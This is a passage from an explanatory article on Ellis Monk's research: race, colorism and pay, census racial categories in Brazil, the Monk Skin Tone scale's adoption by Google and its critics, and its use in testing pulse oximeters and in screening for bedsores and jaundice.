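With the same controls, Black workers earned 87 cents for each dollar white workers earned, so the gap by looks among white men was about as large as the gap between Black and white workers. As with skin tone, this compares a gap between the two ends of a scale with a gap between two averages. Comparing the rows avoids that problem and shows that looks had by far the strongest link with pay among Black workers. The most attractive Black women earned about as much as, or more than, similarly attractive white women, but Black men earned less than white men at every level of attractiveness.

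Interviewers had no guidelines for judging attractiveness. According to *The reality of attractiveness bias* (2021), an economics blog post on the article, Monk and colleagues found that interviewers of different races and genders largely agreed in their ratings and showed almost no sign of favoring their own race. But people who have absorbed the same standard of beauty will also agree, even if that standard favors European features. *Leveraging Genomic Data to Document Within-Race Attractiveness Penalties Among Black Americans* (Taddess, Zhang and Trejo 2026), which Monk co-edited for the journal, used genetic data from Add Health to study this possibility. If beauty ratings partly track racial features, some of the pay gap by looks among Black workers may be due to colorism. An early version of the study by Monk and colleagues controlled for skin color within each racial group, which would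 remove some of that overlap but not the part due to hair or facial features.

Other researchers using Add Health disagree about the cause of the gap. In *Gender and the Returns to Attractiveness*, Wong and Penner (2016) found that attractive people earned about 20 percent more than people of average looks, but that the difference shrank after they controlled for grooming. Some of the advantage may therefore come from effort. *Is There Really a Beauty Premium or an Ugliness Penalty on Earnings?* rejected discrimination as the explanation and attributed the gap to other differences between individuals. Monk's study shows that the link between looks and pay varies greatly by race, but it can't show how much of that link is due to employers' bias.

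The finding that looks matter most for Black workers also depends on the categories Monk criticizes, because he and his co-authors had to ask people their race to find it.

### The case for keeping census categories

Brazil's history is one of the best arguments for official categories. According to *Fact and Myth*, Brazil left race out of its national census for decades after 1890, and had no data on income by race until a household survey in 1976. Without that data, people could easily believe that the country had no racial problem. Hasenbalg and Silva could challenge that belief only because the government had started collecting it.

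Supporters of broad categories also cite the needs of governments and movements. Bailey and Telles, in *Multiracial versus collective black categories*, describe a dispute over whether the Brazilian census should adopt *moreno*, a popular term for people of mixed or brown appearance, or the collective category *negro*. Supporters of *moreno* appealed to people's right to describe themselves, while supporters of *negro* argued that a single category would be the most efficient for redressing discrimination. Loveman, Muniz and Bailey (2012), in *Brazil in black and white?*, report that many scholars favored a black-and-white view of Brazilian inequality. They tested how dropping the brown category would change estimates of that inequality.

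A shared category can also unite people whom color might divide. Monk told his Paris audience that W. E. B. Du Bois had wanted a single "Brown America", in which anyone could lead whatever their shade, while Marcus Garvey had thought dark-skinned people should lead. A skin color scale provides no obvious basis for such solidarity and no obvious cutoff for a university quota, although Brazilian officials have already had to judge appearance. Monk described a light-skinned candidate whom they had denied a reserved place because of how he looked.

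Monk doesn't propose abolishing the categories. In 2021 he called them "only partially disclosive" of how race produces inequality, and in his dissertation he concluded that neither category nor color was the better measure for every outcome. He also argued that relying on categories alone can weaken protection against discrimination. Citing legal research, he noted that American judges may treat a diverse workforce as evidence that an employer does not discriminate. An employer who hires only light-skinned Dominicans could point to them as proof of fairness, which would make it harder for a rejected darker-skinned Dominican to win a case.

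Some newer research combines the two approaches. *Relationally Refracted Model of Inequality*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, links records of 7,105 felony arrests to arrest photographs and examines who stayed in jail before trial. Skin tone and how masculine or feminine people looked were both associated with detention, but particular combinations had different consequences for Black women, white women, Black men and white men. The paper concludes that categories "remain indispensable", provided researchers also measure the cues people use to assign them.

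## The Monk Skin Tone scale, Google and medical devices

Monk created the Monk Skin Tone scale himself, though he used other researchers' scales in his surveys. According to Harvard's *Teaching algorithms about skin tones*, it began with a conversation at home in 2019, when his wife was pregnant. The couple wondered what skin tone their child might have, and she urged him to develop a comprehensive scale. Google's responsible AI team had contacted him about working together. When that work turned to replacing the Fitzpatrick scale, the six-type scale technology companies then relied on, the team learned that Monk had his own.

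Accounts differ on when Google adopted the Monk Skin Tone scale. Simon's 2026 article for Harvard, *Lives saved by sociologist's fix for skin tone bias*, gives the year as 2020. But Dave's 2021 Reuters report, *Google searches for new measure of skin tones to curb bias*, said Google was still working on a replacement for the Fitzpatrick scale in June 2021. Google announced on May 11, 2022, that it had begun using Monk's scale to evaluate its products, according to Axios' *Google adopts more inclusive skin tone model* (2022). In *A closer look at the research*, published the same day, Google wrote that it had largely relied on the Fitzpatrick scale for photo software "until now" and had spent the past year testing Monk's scale with him.

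So the correct date for Google's adoption of the scale is 2022. The earlier date may refer to the start of the team's research, which Google said it had been sharing across the company for two years. A national survey of older Americans had already adopted the scale in 2021, according to *Skin Tone and Medical Devices*, Monk's slides for the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### What was wrong with the Fitzpatrick scale

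Thomas Fitzpatrick, a dermatologist at Harvard Medical School, devised his scale in 1975 to help doctors set doses of ultraviolet light for patients with psoriasis. He sorted white patients into four types by how easily they burned or tanned. About a decade later he added a fifth type for brown skin and a sixth for black skin.

The scale therefore describes how skin reacts to light, which is only loosely related to skin color. Susan Taylor, a dermatologist who founded the Skin of Color Society, told Dave that many people would assume she is a type V, which rarely burns, but that she does burn. In his slides, Monk cites research in which the scale left out most Black people and overstated how many had type IV skin. He adds that the scale's shades may be too dark for many light-skinned people and too light for many dark-skinned people.

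Technology companies adopted the Fitzpatrick scale anyway. In 2014 the body that oversees emojis based five skin tones on it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used it in "Gender Shades", a study which found that facial analysis software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned people more often. Other researchers then used the scale to keep their results comparable. Google had tested a phone feature for measuring pulse on the scale's six skin types and announced that it worked equally well on light and dark skin. Because the scale has so few types for darker skin, a product could pass such a test and still fail for people with the darkest skin.

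### Choosing ten shades

Monk settled on ten shades because people have to use the scale by eye. He told Simon that ten is "pretty much the breaking point" for consistent ratings. Google needed the scale chiefly for annotation, in which people label images that engineers use to train or test software. An older chart by the anthropologist Felix von Luschan has 36 shades. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) considered this potentially too many for annotators to tell apart reliably.

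The scale's ten shades are a compromise, but Victor Casale, a makeup manufacturer who had developed 40 shades of foundation, told Dave that technology standards should have between 12 and 18.

Less is known about how Monk chose the colors. His slides list three sources: his fieldwork in the United States and Brazil, software that generates faces for psychology experiments, and world maps of skin tone and ultraviolet exposure. Reuters' *Google unveils new 10-shade skin tone scale to test AI for bias* adds that he worked in Photoshop and similar programs. None of this explains how he got from those sources to the ten shades, so other researchers cannot repeat the procedure. Monk told Reuters that the Fitzpatrick scale was good at separating lighter shades, but that most people are darker and he had wanted his own scale to serve them better.

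The scale comes in two forms. Annotators use ten shaded spheres, which look more like skin under ordinary light. Researchers who need exact values use ten flat swatches, each with a published color code.

### The tests by Google and Monk

Google and Monk first tested whether people felt the scale represented their skin tone. In *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, Heldreth, Monk and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,214 people in the United States about three scales: Fitzpatrick's, Monk's, and the 40-shade palette of Fenty Beauty, Rihanna's cosmetics company. Respondents, especially women, people of color and people with darker skin, considered the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than the other two. They rated Monk's ten shades about as inclusive as Fenty's 40.

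That is a good result for so short a scale, but it concerns how well people felt represented, and a person can feel represented by a swatch that is noticeably different from their measured color. Finding no meaningful difference between Monk's scale and Fenty's also does not show that the two are equally good.

Schumann and colleagues, including Monk, then tested whether annotators could use the scale consistently. They took 1,515 images and 31 videos of 19 people, who together covered all ten shades, in varied poses and lighting. Monk approved the shade treated as correct for each person. Five professional photographers in India and five in the United States rated one well-lit picture of each person and, about a week later, a harder one. The Indian group's median rating was within one shade of the approved shade for 88.9 percent of the images, and the American group's for 83.4 percent.

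Trained annotators without special expertise did at least as well. For each image, the researchers collected five ratings from each of five countries: India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana. The median of the 25 ratings was within one shade of Monk's rating for every person but one. Annotators were also consistent when they rated 86,809 faces, most of them light-skinned, in ordinary internet pictures.

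Allowing a difference of one shade is stricter on Monk's scale than on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, where earlier researchers had used the same allowance. It covers at most three of Monk's ten shades but can cover half of the Fitzpatrick types. The larger limitation is that nobody measured the 19 people's skin with an instrument. The study therefore shows that trained annotators can learn to see skin tone roughly as Monk does, but not that their ratings are accurate.

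Ratings also varied by country. When rating one person, most of the Indian photographers chose shades 3 to 5 and most of the Americans chose 5 to 7. Schumann and colleagues therefore recommended ten annotators per image, two from each of five regions, when picture quality is poor or unknown. The usual number is three, so this would more than triple the cost of labeling.

In *Skin Deep*, an independent study, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked 165 people in the United States to rate skin tone in photographs, with either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk shades as a guide. The choice of scale made no significant difference to how well participants agreed. Because they marked a range on a continuous line, the experiment did not test choosing from Monk's ten shades against choosing from Fitzpatrick's six. Participants agreed more about faces than about close-ups of skin, and Barrett and colleagues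 suspected that participants might be drawing on the person's apparent race.

### A rival scale built from skin measurements

The most serious criticism of the scale comes from researchers whom Monk had cited in support. In October 2020 a team working with the U.S. Department of Homeland Security advised against using the Fitzpatrick scale to evaluate facial recognition, and Monk reproduced their presentation in his FDA slides. Four years later members of the same team criticized his scale. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2024), which the department funded, proposed a ten-shade alternative derived from 2,517 facial readings with a calibrated color meter.

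The researchers had more than 1,700 volunteers choose their own shade on each scale, then compared the chosen swatch with a meter reading of the volunteer's hand. They measured the error using a standard measure of the distance between two colors. Readings from a person's left and right sides typically differ by about 3.5 units, so no rater could be expected to do better than that. Against a white background, eight of the new scale's ten shades had an average error below 15 units, compared with three of Monk's. Monk's five lightest shades were all less accurate than their counterparts on the new scale.

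Monk had set out to represent darker skin better, so his scale's weakness at the light end is not surprising. The test may also have favored the new scale, since Cook and colleagues used the same kind of meter to build it and to test it. The preference findings are harder for Monk to explain. Black volunteers preferred the new scale to his on both white and gray backgrounds. Asian, Hispanic and white volunteers preferred Monk's on white and the new one on gray.

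In a second study, 1,523 people rated photographs of eight faces, four Black and four white. Raters of every race judged the white faces lighter than Black faces with the same measured skin lightness. The difference was about two shades on either scale, so Cook and colleagues' own scale did not solve the problem.

If annotators see skin color partly through race, their labels bring race back into software tests. This is a problem because engineers turned to skin tone for something more objective than race. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of image generators from Google and OpenAI, still describes Monk's scale as a way to separate skin tone from race. Recruiting a more varied group of annotators did not help in Cook and colleagues' study, but they varied the annotators' race, whereas Schumann and colleagues had recommended varying their country.

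Monk does not seem to have answered the critique in print, but his 2018 warning that machines might not register color as people see it suggests a reply. If people see a Black face as darker than a meter reading indicates, a sociologist needs to record that perception too. This reasoning works for a survey of inequality but not for a camera, which responds to the light that reaches its sensor.

Human raters have an advantage over software that reads color from a photograph, because they can largely correct for exposure. Cook and colleagues used pictures from three cameras, and the measured lightness of the faces differed by up to 23 units between cameras. The raters' choices shifted by the equivalent of only five or six units.

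More recent uses of the scale avoid human raters. Borek (2025), in *Improving Image Equity*, evaluated printed charts of Monk's shades for testing cameras. The charts avoid racial bias in ratings but depend on accurate colors, so the criticism of the lighter shades matters more there. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) mentions Monk's scale but, instead of using fixed shades, measures lightness and hue directly from generated images.

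### Monk's views on AI

Monk argues that developers who do not deliberately design for all skin tones will make products that work worse for some people. Reuters reported that he had felt dehumanized by cameras that failed to detect his face. In 2022 he told Harvard that he hoped other companies would audit their products across all skin tones, "whether that's using the Monk Skin Tone Scale or not".

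Google uses the scale to check whether its face-detection models work equally well on all skin tones. It also uses the scale in search, where it let users filter makeup searches by skin tone and began showing a wider range of people in general image searches. Monk supported the search changes too, and complained that a search for "cute babies" could return only babies who looked white.

The case for the first use is stronger, because a face detector either finds a face or misses it. Deciding whom a search should show requires a judgment about fair representation, which companies can get wrong. In 2024 Google's Gemini image generator produced American founding fathers who appeared to be Black, Asian and Native American, and the company apologized. AP's *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025) recounts the episode but does not connect it with Monk's scale.

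Adopting a scale does not guarantee better products either. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Google's responsible AI team, warned in 2022 that problems could persist if companies had too little data for some tones or if annotators were biased. In the 2026 study of image generators, Google's Imagen 4 Fast produced the least varied skin tones of the models tested, and its tones were lighter on average than those of two competitors.

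By 2025, a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives had subpoenaed Google and other technology companies over their efforts to reduce bias in AI. Monk told AP that his scale's future was safe because dozens of products already used it. Google wants to sell to people in India, China and Africa, he said, and "that part is kind of DEI-immune", referring to diversity, equity and inclusion programs. But he thought funding for new projects could fall as the political mood shifted and companies hurried products to market. A worldwide market gives Google a reason to make cameras that work on dark skin, but it does less to support research with no obvious buyer.

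### Pulse oximeters

Monk's own federal funding ended in 2025. In 2022 he had won a New Innovator Award from the National Institutes of Health, which led him to start a project on pulse oximeters. Simon puts the award at $2.5 million and writes that Monk was the first sociologist to receive it. Those details and the termination come from Harvard's account, which gives no reason for ending the funding.

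A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates the oxygen in the blood from the light that passes through. Dark skin absorbs more of that light, and some devices then read too high, which Monk calls "colorism baked into the device". A patient with dangerously low oxygen may appear healthy, and doctors may delay treatment.

Existing rules required manufacturers to include at least two "darkly pigmented" people, or 15 percent of participants, in their tests. In his slides, Monk asked who counted as darkly pigmented. A company could meet the requirement by testing people with medium brown skin and learn little about how its device worked on darker skin.

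In January 2025 the FDA proposed a more precise approach in a nonbinding draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*. It recommends using Monk's scale together with the individual typology angle, which is calculated from instrument readings of skin color, and includes an appendix on printing his color charts. This matches Monk's advice to collect both kinds of measure, so that a test doesn't depend on human judgment alone. Simon writes that Monk co-authored the guidance, but the document names only an FDA center as its issuer. Monk may have advised on it, but his authorship is unconfirmed.

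Simon also credits Monk as a co-author of a 2026 test of 34 oximeters on 155 people, and writes that only one device passed the FDA's anticipated criteria. That is accurate but incomplete. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* reports that result for groups of 24 participants. In groups of that size, 28 devices met the 2017 international standard, 22 met the FDA's 2013 guidance, and 21 met the anticipated international criteria. More devices passed with larger groups, and 18 could pass or fail depending on which participants the researchers included.

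Eleven of the 34 devices overestimated oxygen levels more in people with dark skin than in people with light skin. The problem is real but varies by device, so Simon's statement that the study "proved the devices were faulty" overstates the result.

### Bedsores and jaundice

Harvard's headline claim that the scale has saved lives is based largely on two other uses. At a 900-bed hospital in Los Angeles, nurses received 15 minutes of training and a two-dollar badge showing Monk's shades, to help them spot early bedsores on dark skin. Simon reports that these injuries fell by 94 percent but mentions no control group, so the drop could also be due to the training itself, closer attention to patients' skin, or an unusually bad period beforehand.

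The other use is a nine-dollar ruler for detecting jaundice in newborns. Jaundice can cause brain damage or death, and staff can easily miss it on darker skin. Simon reports no jaundice deaths among 930 infants screened in western Kenya since January 2025, again without mentioning a control group. The underlying death rate could still be as high as about three per thousand, so the result cannot show that the ruler prevented any deaths. A larger project is now screening 5,400 infants in Ghana, India, Pakistan, Kenya and Zambia.
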